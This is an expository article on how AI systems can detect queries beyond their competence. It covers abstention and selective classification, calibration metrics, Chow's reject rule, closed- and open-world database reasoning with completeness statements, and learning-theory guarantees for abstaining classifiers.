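# Can an AI system reliably recognize queries outside its competence?

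## What it means to recognize a query outside one's competence

An AI system's competence boundary separates the queries it answers correctly at a stated rate, say 95 times in 100, from those it does not. Recognizing a query outside that boundary means detecting, before answering, that the answer would probably be wrong or that no right answer exists. In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow studied a version of this problem by working out when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify its input. Later researchers have studied it under the names reject option, selective classification, out-of-distribution detection and, for language models, abstention. A system with this ability can pass a hard case to a person, look something up or ask the user a question, instead of giving a wrong answer in the same tone as a correct one.

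A chain of veterinary clinics might offer pet owners an assistant built on a language model that also accepts pictures. One owner uploads a thermal-camera image of a limping horse and asks which leg is inflamed, but the assistant's training pictures were all ordinary photographs of cats and dogs. Another owner asks for the opening hours of a clinic that opened last week, which the training data doesn't include. The manager of a boarding kennel asks for a rota that fits forty dogs into twelve runs under thirty rules about which dogs can share. Her message contains every fact the task needs, but the puzzle is beyond the assistant's skill. A third owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her dog. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to show how a query can lack an answer, since the dose depends on the dog's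 weight, which the owner left out.

A question can be unanswerable because it lacks information or because it rests on a false premise, as in "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", an example from *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). In both cases the question itself is flawed, so even a better system would have to decline it as asked. The kennel rota, by contrast, is outside this assistant's competence but may be easy for the next one. A system with newer data could also supply the new clinic's opening hours. Questions about events after a model's training are one of AbstentionBench's six scenarios that call for abstention.

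Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether language models can tell these situations apart. The models could answer a question, report that it was ambiguous or incomplete, or report that it exceeded their abilities. The researchers counted a question as beyond a model's abilities if it was answerable but the model got it wrong. Most of the 18 models were fair at spotting flawed questions but erratic at spotting their own limits. On mathematics problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B got 80.0% of the answerable ones right but scored 0 out of 100 on recognizing its own failures, while the version without extended reasoning scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning instils an expectation that a solution must exist. The distinction matters in practice because the dosage question requires asking the owner her dog's weight, while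 the rota requires a scheduling program.

Systems also decline queries on ethical grounds. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats human values as a third reason to abstain, alongside the query and the model's knowledge. An assistant that refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog may be able to answer, so such refusals are not evidence about competence.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

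In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs the model gets right, and show that this set only partly overlaps with the training distribution. They argue that recognizing queries outside a model's competence therefore takes more than detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data.

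They illustrate this by gradually brightening photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. An image classifier correctly identified 93.7% of the original pictures, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No clear point in this decline marks where the pictures become "out of distribution". The classifier still recognized one of the cats at the brightest setting, and it misidentified a frog in an unaltered photograph. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs would have rejected the correct answer about the cat and accepted the wrong one about the frog.

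Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector from the known labels to measure how much it would help. When the unfamiliar inputs belonged to classes the model had never seen, the detector in most cases still missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on familiar inputs. It did worse when the inputs were distorted or deliberately manipulated. The 7% figure also understates the share of errors the detector would miss where novel images are rarer than in the test. For example, a classifier that errs on 6.3% of familiar images makes about 106 errors on a hundred familiar images and a hundred from new classes, and a perfect detector catches 100 of them. If only one image in a hundred is novel, the classifier makes about seven errors per hundred images and the detector catches one.

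A classifier can become better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs while becoming worse at recognizing its own mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one classifier, the second with CutMix, which pastes patches of training pictures into each other. The CutMix copy was better at telling handwritten digits from the photographs it was built for, but worse at telling its mistakes from its correct predictions on those photographs. Li and colleagues therefore check separately whether each input is familiar and, if it is, whether the predicted label deserves trust.

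### What the absence of a fact means

The clinic's missing opening hours also raise the question of how a system should interpret the absence of a record. There are two standard defaults.

A system that makes the closed-world assumption treats any statement it cannot derive from its knowledge base as false. Similarly, if an appointment book has no entry for Tuesday at three, the receptionist assumes the slot is free. With a simple table of facts, the assumption settles every yes-or-no question, so the system never has to answer "I don't know". Its answers are right as long as the table is complete.

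Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the system cannot derive from its stored facts may be true or false. Staff at the same clinic have to treat their allergy records this way, because a file with no mention of penicillin shows only that nobody has recorded a reaction. The drawback is that the system must answer many questions with "unknown". Designers can combine the two defaults with completeness statements, which explicitly assert that a system has all the facts of a certain kind, such as every appointment this week.

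Both defaults are boundary assumptions, which are assumptions about what cases can arise or what facts a system has. Learned systems have them too, usually without anyone writing them down. A classifier that divides all its probability between "cat" and "dog" has a built-in assumption that every picture shows one or the other. Given a picture of a frog, it must still assign at least 50% to one of the two.

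### Measuring abstention

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, whether by saying "I don't know", asking for missing information or pointing out a flaw in the question. Abstention rates from different studies are not always comparable because definitions vary. Wen and colleagues do not count reframing a question as abstention, but the grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* credit a model that corrects a false premise and then answers the corrected question.

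The table below lists ten queries to the veterinary assistant, with invented figures. For each query, the assistant estimates the probability that its answer is right and gives the answer only if that probability exceeds 0.8. Where it abstains, the table shows whether its best guess would have been right.

| Query | Stated probability | Answer or best guess | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is a cat pregnant? | 0.99 | right | answers |
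| Prednisone dose, weight not given | 0.97 | wrong | answers |
| Are grapes safe for dogs? | 0.96 | right | answers |
| Which breed is in this clear photograph? | 0.94 | right | answers |
| How often should a puppy have worming tablets? | 0.91 | right | answers |
| What is kennel cough? | 0.88 | right | answers |
| What is 12 kg in pounds? | 0.85 | right | answers |
| Opening hours of the new clinic | 0.60 | wrong | abstains |
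| Inflamed leg in the thermal image | 0.45 | right | abstains |
| Rota for forty dogs | 0.20 | wrong | abstains |

Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered queries, here 1 of 7, or about 14%. In the notation of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers query $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

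$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

Neither coverage nor the error rate means much alone. If the assistant answered everything, coverage would be 100% and the error rate 30%. With a cutoff of 0.98, it would make no errors but answer only one question in ten. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that both extremes are useless in practice. Researchers therefore often plot risk against coverage over all possible cutoffs.

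A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, described in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). To calculate it, one sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The assistant's seven answers average 93% confidence and 86% accuracy, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few answers.

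A well-calibrated system may still be unable to pick out its own errors. If the assistant had given all ten answers 70% confidence, its calibration on this set would be perfect, because seven are right, but its confidence would not show which three are wrong. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a detector separates bad cases from good ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as the chance that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

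In the table, three wrong answers and seven right ones make 21 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the lower stated probability in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 67%. The confident mistake about prednisone accounts for six of the seven misordered pairs. Halving every stated probability would leave the AUROC at 67% but make the calibration much worse, because the average confidence would be 39% while 70% of the answers are right.

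An AUROC also depends on which cases the system is meant to flag. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) separates predicting errors from detecting inputs outside the training distribution. A high score on one task does not imply a high score on the other.

### Chow's rule

Where should the cutoff lie? Chow answered this in 1957 and worked out the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. If the system's best answer to a query is right with probability $p$, then answering has an expected cost of $1-p$ and abstaining has a cost of $c$. Answering is cheaper when $1-p < c$, that is, when

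$$p > 1-c.$$

The total expected cost is the sum over all queries, so choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each query minimizes the total. The table's cutoff of 0.8 comes from Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$, which makes one error as bad as five abstentions. Under this rule, the assistant's total cost is 1.6 (1 for the wrong dose and 0.6 for three abstentions), compared with 3 if it had answered everything. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes, the rule requires knowing only which side of the cutoff $p$ falls on, not its exact value.

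Assigning a numerical penalty to abstention is often awkward, and a designer may prefer to cap the error rate or fix the share of queries the system must answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that these versions of the problem lead to the same kind of strategy, differing only in the threshold: answer when the expected error on a query is below the threshold, abstain when it is above, and, if necessary, toss a weighted coin when it is equal. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies this idea to a language model whose prompt includes a sentence conveying the reward for abstaining, with values from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, a reward of $c$ for abstaining makes it worth answering only when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p > c$.

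All of this assumes that $p$ is trustworthy. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes Chow's result as the optimal trade-off for a known likelihood ratio, which in practice means the system has been given the true probabilities. A learned system has only estimates, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors. The prednisone question is an extreme case. The assistant's estimate of 0.97 gives answering an expected loss of 0.03, but the actual loss is 1 because no single dose is right without the dog's weight. If the assistant had estimated 0.1, the same rule would have produced a total loss of 0.8 over the ten queries, half as much. A system using Chow's rule still needs a way to get good probabilities, especially for queries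 unlike any it has seen.

### Three senses of "reliably"

A claim that a system reliably recognizes its limits can rest on a proved bound on its error rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* proves such a bound for a method that takes a trained classifier, a sample of labelled cases and a target error rate, and chooses which queries to answer. The selective risk, which is the error rate on the answered queries, stays within the target except with a small probability that the user sets in advance. The guarantee covers only future queries from the same source as the sample.

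The claim can also rest on a measured rate, such as the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains in a test. Measurement needs no theory of how the model works, but the result may not hold for a different mix of questions, and scoring adds errors. In AbstentionBench, another language model judges whether a response counts as an abstention, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. A test with too few questions can also miss errors. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 300 independent queries without a mistake.

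The remaining kind of evidence is the system's record in use. This record covers the queries people actually ask, including those no test designer thought of, but it seldom includes the correct answers. If the system gives an owner the wrong dose for her dog and she sees no ill effect, she doesn't report it, and the error never enters the record.

The evidence below is ordered from proofs to experiments to cases from deployment. It begins with logical systems, whose designers explicitly state which queries fall within the system's competence.

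## Proofs about systems whose boundaries are declared

Suppose the help desk at Bergen airport answers questions from a small database of today's flights. The database covers four cities and holds three invented facts: there are direct flights from Bergen to Oslo, from Oslo to Bergen and from Oslo to Tromsø. The fourth city, Aberdeen, has no flights listed. Four cities allow twelve direct routes, so the database lists three and has nothing on the other nine. It also contains two rules for journeys with changes:

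1. If there is a direct flight from $x$ to $y$, a passenger can get from $x$ to $y$.
2. If there is a direct flight from $x$ to $z$, and a passenger can get from $z$ to $y$, then a passenger can get from $x$ to $y$.

Suppose a passenger asks a system whether there is a direct flight from Bergen to Aberdeen, and the system cannot derive one from its data. The right answer, "no" or "unknown", depends on whether the system assumes that data is complete.

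### The closed-world assumption

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, turned the closed-world assumption into a formal rule. The rule goes through every basic statement that the database's vocabulary allows, such as "there is a direct flight from Bergen to Aberdeen", and adds the negation of each one that the database cannot prove. If $DB$ stands for the stored facts and rules, the added statements are

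$$N = \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\},$$

where $P(c)$ is a basic statement about named things $c$ and $\nvdash$ means "does not prove". A closed-world answer is anything that follows from $DB$ and $N$ together.

For the timetable, $N$ contains nine statements that there is no direct flight, one for each unlisted route. The two rules prove four journeys (the three direct ones, and Bergen to Tromsø by way of Oslo), so $N$ also contains statements ruling out the other eight. The passenger gets the answer "no".

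The database doesn't need to store these negations, which saves a lot of space because false statements usually far outnumber true ones. Reiter proved that a system can answer such queries by finding what the original database proves and combining the results. To list the cities without a direct flight from Bergen, it finds those with one (Oslo) and subtracts them from the possible destinations, which leaves Tromsø and Aberdeen. Reiter warned that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain", though he thought this presumption was warranted in most applications.

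Some kinds of partial knowledge make the rule produce a contradiction. Suppose the desk adds a notice that an extra flight will leave Bergen tonight for either Aberdeen or Tromsø. The database cannot prove that there is a flight to Aberdeen, so the rule adds that there is none, and it does the same for Tromsø. Together, these additions contradict the notice. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the database now proves both that Oslo has a flight to Aberdeen and that it doesn't. Without the rule, the system could have answered "Aberdeen or Tromsø", which Reiter calls an indefinite answer. Later versions of the rule avoid the contradiction by not adding negations of statements that are part of an unresolved "or".

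Reiter also proved that a consistent Horn database stays consistent when the closed-world rule adds negations. Horn databases are a large class in which no rule has an "or" in its conclusion. They may contain "if A and B, then C" or "A and B are never both true", but not "if A, then B or C".

The proof uses a world in which the provable basic statements are true and all others are false. Rules of the first kind hold there because if A and B are both provable, so is C. Rules of the second kind hold because a consistent database that forbids A and B together cannot prove both. The facts, the rules and the added negations can therefore all be true together. The timetable without the notice is Horn, so its closed-world answers never contradict each other, even if half the day's flights are missing.

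### Negation as failure

To apply Reiter's rule, a program must determine which statements have no proof. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a procedure that infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The programming language Prolog handles negation this way. Given the query about a direct flight from Bergen to Aberdeen, a Prolog program compares it with each of the three stored flights, finds no match and answers "no".

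Clark justified the inference with a "completed" database, in which each definition's "if" becomes "if and only if". In the completed timetable, there is a direct flight from $x$ to $y$ if and only if the pair is Bergen–Oslo, Oslo–Bergen or Oslo–Tromsø. The completed database also includes the premise that different names stand for different cities. It then follows by ordinary logic that there is no direct flight from Bergen to Aberdeen. The program's unstated assumption that the list is complete is now a premise that anyone can read and dispute.

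The procedure works only if the search for proofs ends. Suppose the passenger is willing to change planes. There is no direct flight to Aberdeen, so the program tries the second rule with Oslo as the first stop and looks for a way from Oslo to Aberdeen. Oslo has no direct flight there either, but it has one to Bergen, so the program looks for a way from Bergen to Aberdeen, which is the query it started with. Reiter's rule gives "no" because no proof exists, but a simple program repeats this loop forever.

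The completed database neither proves nor refutes that passengers can get from Bergen to Aberdeen. They could get there from Bergen because they can from Oslo, and from Oslo because they can from Bergen, and this circular explanation satisfies both "if and only if" definitions. The search and the completed database agree here for a general reason. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved that for Horn programs a search can end in failure for exactly those basic statements that the completed database refutes. Clark had already proved one direction of this, and they proved the other. A program can reach the same "no" as Reiter's rule by keeping a list of the questions it is already working on and dropping any branch that returns to one of them.

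### The open-world reading

Description logics are formal languages for stating how classes of things relate to each other. They use the open-world assumption, as does OWL, the web ontology language built on them. This assumption suits the web, where one site may publish facts that another lacks. Imielinski (1999), reviewing *On Closed World Data Bases*, calls the closed-world and open-world readings equally reasonable ways to interpret a database.

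An open-world system considers every complete state of affairs that agrees with what it has stored. Each of the nine unlisted routes may or may not exist, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible timetables. An answer is certain if it is correct in all of them and possible if it is correct in at least one. Adapting the notation of *Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (2019), with $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of possible timetables and $Q(D)$ for the answers to query $Q$ in timetable $D$,

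$$\text{certain}(Q) = \{t : t \in Q(D) \text{ for every } D \in \mathcal{D}\}.$$

Oslo is a destination from Bergen in all 512 timetables, so it is a certain answer. Aberdeen is a destination in 256 of them, so the passenger who got "no" under the closed-world assumption now gets "unknown".

The open-world reading can also accommodate the notice about the extra flight. The notice rules out the 128 timetables in which Bergen has a flight to neither Aberdeen nor Tromsø. Given the remaining 384, neither city is certain to be a destination, but Bergen certainly has a flight to somewhere other than Oslo.

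Questions containing "not" are harder to answer with certainty. No city is certain to lack a flight from Bergen except, trivially, Bergen itself. Reiter found the same problem with a table showing which of four teachers taught which students. Two teachers had no entry for student B, yet an open-world query for the teachers who do not teach B returned nobody. *Querying Incomplete Data* (2023) notes that the notion of certain answers is sometimes too restrictive, since some queries have none.

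They can also take a long time to compute. Each additional unlisted route doubles the number of possible timetables. Shortcuts exist for many queries, but *Uncertainty Annotated Databases* notes that the general problem is coNP-hard, which means that no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Systems commonly pick the most likely world and answer as if it were real. This is fast, but the user can no longer see which answers are certain and which are guesses.

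### Declaring which parts are complete

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built completeness statements into a planner for a software agent that carried out tasks on a Unix computer. The Unix command `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. After running it on the directory /tex, the agent could record which files were there and that there were no others. The output gave no information about which files were absent from other directories.

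The agent kept two databases, one of facts and one of completeness statements. To evaluate a basic statement, it followed three steps:

1. If the statement is in the database of facts, return the stored value, true or false.
2. If it is not, check whether a completeness statement covers it. If one does, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

The help desk could do the same by loading the airport's departure board and adding the statement "every direct flight leaving Bergen today is in this database". The three policies then give different answers.

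| Query | Closed world | Open world | Completeness statement for Bergen departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight from Bergen to Oslo? | yes | yes | yes |
| Direct flight from Bergen to Aberdeen? | no | unknown | no |
| Direct flight from Tromsø to Aberdeen? | no | unknown | unknown |
| Bergen to Aberdeen with changes? | no | unknown | unknown |

The last row shows why a system has to work out which completeness statements a query depends on. The list of departures from Bergen is complete, but there may be an unlisted flight to Aberdeen from Oslo or Tromsø. Levy's method, which he published in 1996 and patented as *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers* (1999), checks whether inserting missing facts could change the answer. Here a flight from Tromsø to Aberdeen would change it. Completeness statements for departures from Bergen, Oslo and Tromsø would rule out any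 such insertion, so the answer would be "no", whether or not the list of departures from Aberdeen was complete.

Database researchers had developed completeness statements earlier. In *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, Motro (1986) objected that people always apply the closed-world assumption to a whole database, when it often holds only for parts. In his example, a music catalogue contains every recording on the CBS label and every recording of works by French composers. A request for all CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony gets a complete answer, while a request for all opera recordings gets a partial one, which the system can mark as complete for French composers. A user who finds nothing can learn whether the recording does not exist or is just missing from the catalogue.

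Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, call the region in which a table is complete its "window of expertise". They describe a telephone list that is complete for members of a computer science department but not for outside collaborators. In their notation, the completeness statement is

$$\text{LCWA}(\text{Telephone}(p,t),\ \text{Department}(p,\text{CS})).$$

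It means that if person $p$ belongs to computer science, then $t$ is one of their numbers exactly when the table lists it for them. Bart Delvaux belongs to the department, so a query about a number not listed for him returns "no", while the same query about Lien Desmet, a philosopher, returns "unknown", even though both answers come from the same table.

An agent can also use completeness statements to decide when to stop searching. Golden and colleagues gave their agent 22 file-handling problems, 13 of them solvable. With completeness statements, it examined 420 plans, executed 55 steps and used 109 seconds of processor time. Without them, it examined 3,707 plans, executed 724 steps and used 966 seconds, and it hit the 100-second limit on eight problems. Much of the difference came from unachievable goals, for which the agent without completeness statements kept searching the same places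 again.

These statements can become false. If someone moves a new file into /tex, the agent may no longer have the lengths of all files there. *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (Golden, Weld and Etzioni, 1994) and *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni and colleagues, 1997) give methods for updating completeness information as the world changes. The planner's own actions are easy to track, but for changes made by others, it relied on the assumption that none would happen unobserved faster than it could plan and act.

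### "If it were so, I would know it"

People make similar inferences about themselves. Someone who has never heard that they have an older brother concludes that they don't, because anyone with an older brother would normally know. The same person would not conclude that there is no flight from Tromsø to Aberdeen just because they had never heard of one.

Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, developed autoepistemic logic to describe this kind of reasoning. It adds to ordinary logic an operator $L$, where $LP$ means "I believe P". For an ideally rational agent, $LP$ is true exactly when P is among the agent's beliefs. The inference about the flight to Aberdeen then has three steps:

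1. The system holds $P \rightarrow LP$: if there were a direct flight from Bergen to Aberdeen, I would believe that there was.
2. P is not among its beliefs, so $LP$ is false.
3. Therefore P is false.

The first step serves as a completeness statement, expressed as one of the system's own beliefs. If the system lacks that premise for flights from Tromsø, it cannot conclude anything from its ignorance about them. The reasoning is also "nonmonotonic", meaning that new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. When the desk enters a flight to Aberdeen, P becomes one of the system's beliefs and the system withdraws its earlier "no".

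### The guarantee and its limits

Suppose that every stored fact, rule and completeness statement is true. Then the real timetable is one of the possible timetables that agree with all of them. The system answers "yes" only if the queried statement is true in every possible timetable, and "no" only if it is false in every one, so both answers are correct for the real timetable. It answers "unknown" if the possible timetables disagree, in which case its information leaves the matter open.

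In the previous section's terms, the selective risk is zero at any coverage. Few other guarantees about recognizing ignorance are this strong, because the proof involves no probabilities and holds for any mix of queries, including adversarial ones.

Such a proof rests on premises that the system cannot check. The three stored flight records would still be true if Bergen had a fourth flight, so they don't imply that the list is complete. A system can sometimes derive completeness from another premise. Golden and colleagues' planner had an axiom that each file has only one word count, so once it found a file's count, it could conclude that there was no other. But the programmers supplied that axiom. In the departure board example, the completeness statement is only as reliable as the desk's reason for believing that the board shows every flight.

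The other limit is computational. Full first-order logic, which lets statements combine "for all" and "there exists" without restriction, can express most of mathematics. A program can list all valid proofs in order of length, so it will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it has a proof. So no program can always detect when a statement has no proof, because running it alongside the search for proofs would settle every case.

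This makes "unknown" the hardest of the three answers to reach. To give it, a system must show that neither the statement nor its negation has a proof, but in full first-order logic the search for a proof may never end. Designers can set a time limit, but then "unknown" means only that the system did not find a proof in time.

Restricted languages avoid the problem. Reiter's databases contain only finitely many named objects and no functions for constructing new ones, so a program can in principle check every possibility. Description logics typically give up some expressive power so that reasoning always terminates. Motro considered using general theorem proving to compare queries with completeness statements but rejected it as impractical and undecidable. He instead adopted a simpler form of statement that ordinary database operations can process along with the data.

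Speed may require further restrictions. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, present a fast method that finds every conclusion their form of completeness statement supports. Denecker and colleagues found the general problem intractable and developed an approximation. A system that uses it may answer "unknown" when its data justify a "yes" or "no", but its definite answers are sound.

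### One false completeness statement

Suppose a partner airline also runs flights from Bergen, including one to Aberdeen at 16:40, but nobody loaded these flights into the database. Denecker and colleagues list incomplete transfers like this among the causes of missing data, along with poor maintenance and accidental deletion.

The gap does no harm as long as the database is not declared complete. A passenger who asks about a flight to Aberdeen gets "unknown" and asks at another desk. Then an administrator, who mistakenly believes that the transfer included every airline, adds a statement that the database contains all departures from Bergen. The system now finds no flight to Aberdeen, finds that the completeness statement covers the question, and answers "no". Each step is valid, but the answer is wrong and looks the same as a correct "no" about a flight to Lima.

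No internal check reveals the mistake, because all the stored flights are real and the database is Horn and consistent. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, introduces his logic with an old puzzle about why "P is true, but he doesn't believe P" is a sensible remark, while "P is true, but I don't believe P" is very odd. Similarly, the partner airline's staff can point out that there is a flight to Aberdeen that the help desk's system lacks, but the system cannot derive this about itself, because if it could derive the flight, it would have it.

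The false "no" can also cause other errors. If another rule tells the desk to book a coach for passengers whose destination has no flight, the desk will book one for a passenger whose destination does have a flight. An agent like Golden and colleagues' planner would also never make the query to the partner airline that could correct the error, because it skips any information-gathering step whose result a completeness statement already covers.

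Correcting an error may leave its cause in place. If a clerk enters the missing flight by hand, the answer about Aberdeen changes to "yes", but the completeness statement doesn't conflict with the new entry and stays in force, so the system still answers "no" about the partner's other flights. An independent count would help reveal the gap. If the airport authority reports 41 departures and the database holds 38, something is missing. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey, covers statements about how many facts of a kind there are, as well as completeness statements. The count must also come from outside the system, and it may be wrong.

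The same risk exists wherever a system relies on a declared boundary, such as a classifier's fixed list of classes or a driverless car's approved operating conditions.

### The cost of answering "unknown"

Dropping all completeness statements would remove this risk but would greatly reduce coverage. For the twelve direct routes in the small timetable, the open-world reading gives three answers of "yes" and nine of "unknown", so coverage is 25%. It never gives a "no". The completeness statement for Bergen settles the routes to Tromsø and Aberdeen, which raises coverage to five in twelve, or about 42%.

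Coverage gets worse as databases grow. A timetable for 100 cities has 9,900 possible routes. If flights exist on 500 of them and the database lists 495 of those, the closed-world assumption answers "no" for the 9,405 unlisted routes and is wrong about five. The open-world reading avoids those five errors by answering "unknown" for all 9,405. If passengers asked about every route equally often, the open-world reading would be worthwhile only if one wrong "no" did more damage than 1,881 answers of "unknown". Real passengers ask more often about routes that exist, so wrong answers are more frequent than these figures suggest, but the closed-world assumption is still probably the better choice for a timetable.

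Allergy records are different because a wrong "no" can be dangerous. Suppose that 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are allergic to penicillin and the files mention it for 60 of them. Then 940 files contain no mention, and 40 of those are misleading. A wrong "no" has to be only about 24 times as bad as an "unknown" for the open-world reading to be better, and a severe allergic reaction is much worse than the trouble of asking the patient. The better default therefore depends on how many facts are missing and how much harm an error does, and neither can be determined from the database alone.

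A system can also answer a related query instead of returning "unknown". *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) gives algorithms that find the closest broader or narrower query that the database can answer completely. For example, suppose a passenger asks which flights from Bergen have a wheelchair lift, but the data on lifts has gaps. A broader query returns all flights from Bergen, a list that is sure to include every flight with a lift. If the lift data is complete for one airline, a narrower query returns that airline's flights with lifts, and the system can tell the passenger that the list is complete for that airline.

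## Theorems on what a learned system can guarantee by abstaining

The help desk's system could answer with certainty because it checked every timetable consistent with its records. A system that learns from examples can do something similar with rules. Its designer specifies a set of candidate rules, the system discards any that don't fit the examples, and it answers a query only if all the remaining rules give the same answer.

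Suppose a courier adds a surcharge to parcels above a weight limit, and an online shop wants to predict the surcharge without knowing the limit. In the shop's records, the heaviest parcel without a surcharge weighed 9.8 kg and the lightest with one weighed 10.1 kg. Any limit between the two fits the records. The shop's system can therefore answer "no surcharge" for a 7 kg parcel and "surcharge" for a 12 kg parcel, but it has to abstain on a 10 kg parcel.

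### Answering only where the rules agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this strategy perfect selective classification because the system never errs on a query it answers. This is because if the true rule is among the candidates and the examples are correct, the examples never eliminate it, so any unanimous answer is also the true rule's answer.

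How often must the shop's system abstain? Suppose future parcels come from the same source as the $m$ recorded ones, and measure the zone of doubt by the share of parcels that fall in it. On one side of the limit, the zone can hold more than a share $s$ only if all $m$ recorded parcels missed a region with that share, which has probability $(1-s)^m$. The average share on that side is therefore at most

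$$\int_0^1 (1-s)^m\,ds = \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

Both sides together hold at most $2/(m+1)$, or about $2/m$. The system abstains on about 2% of new parcels when 100 have been recorded, and on about 0.2% when 1,000 have been recorded.

Only the abstention rate depends on where the new parcels come from. If the shop starts selling a product that weighs exactly 10 kg, the system abstains on every order for it and still makes no errors. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses this property for streams of queries that an adversary can tamper with. A perfect selective classifier makes no errors on these streams either, so one can judge it only by how often it abstains on the ordinary queries.

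No other strategy can answer more queries and still guarantee zero errors. Suppose another system answers a query on which two surviving rules disagree. Both rules fit the examples, so either could be the true one, and the system's answer is wrong under at least one of them.

For a finite set $F$ of candidate rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples,

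$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 20 rules and 1,000 examples, coverage is at least 98.3% with 95% confidence. To prove the bound, suppose a set of rules agrees on less than a share $1-\varepsilon$ of queries. Any example outside the region where they agree would eliminate at least one of them, so they all remain only if all $m$ examples fall inside it, which has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $2^{|F|}$ possible sets of remaining rules, so the probability that coverage is below $1-\varepsilon$ is at most $2^{|F|}(1-\varepsilon)^m$.

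With infinitely many candidates, coverage can drop to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with an example in which the candidates are straight lines and the points lie on two separable arcs that bulge towards each other. A new point always lies just outside the region enclosed by the examples from its arc, so some line that fits every example separates the new point from them. Other lines that fit the examples put it on the same side as them, so the system abstains on every new point, however many examples it has.

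A system that tolerates a few errors can answer every query on the same problem with high accuracy. By a classic bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, any line that fits 10,000 examples misclassifies fewer than 0.7% of new points, with 95% confidence. Eliminating that remaining error on this problem would require abstaining on every query.

The arcs are a worst case. If the data come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener can guarantee substantial coverage for linear classifiers given enough examples. The system can decide whether to abstain without listing the surviving lines. It adds the query to the examples with a positive label, then with a negative one, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the two classes. If a line can separate them both times, the system abstains.

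Real data often contain errors, so there may be no candidate rule that fits them perfectly. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) drop the assumption of noise-free data. Under certain conditions on the learning problem, their strategy performs as well as the best rule on the queries it answers, and it declines a smaller share of queries as examples accumulate. The strategy requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is computationally hard, so in practice they use an approximation.

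### Queries in any order

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) examines what a system can guarantee if its queries arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. In the paper's KWIK framework, the system must either answer within a set tolerance or reply "I don't know", after which it receives feedback on the true answer. A single answer outside the tolerance makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen level. The total number of "I don't know" replies must also be capped.

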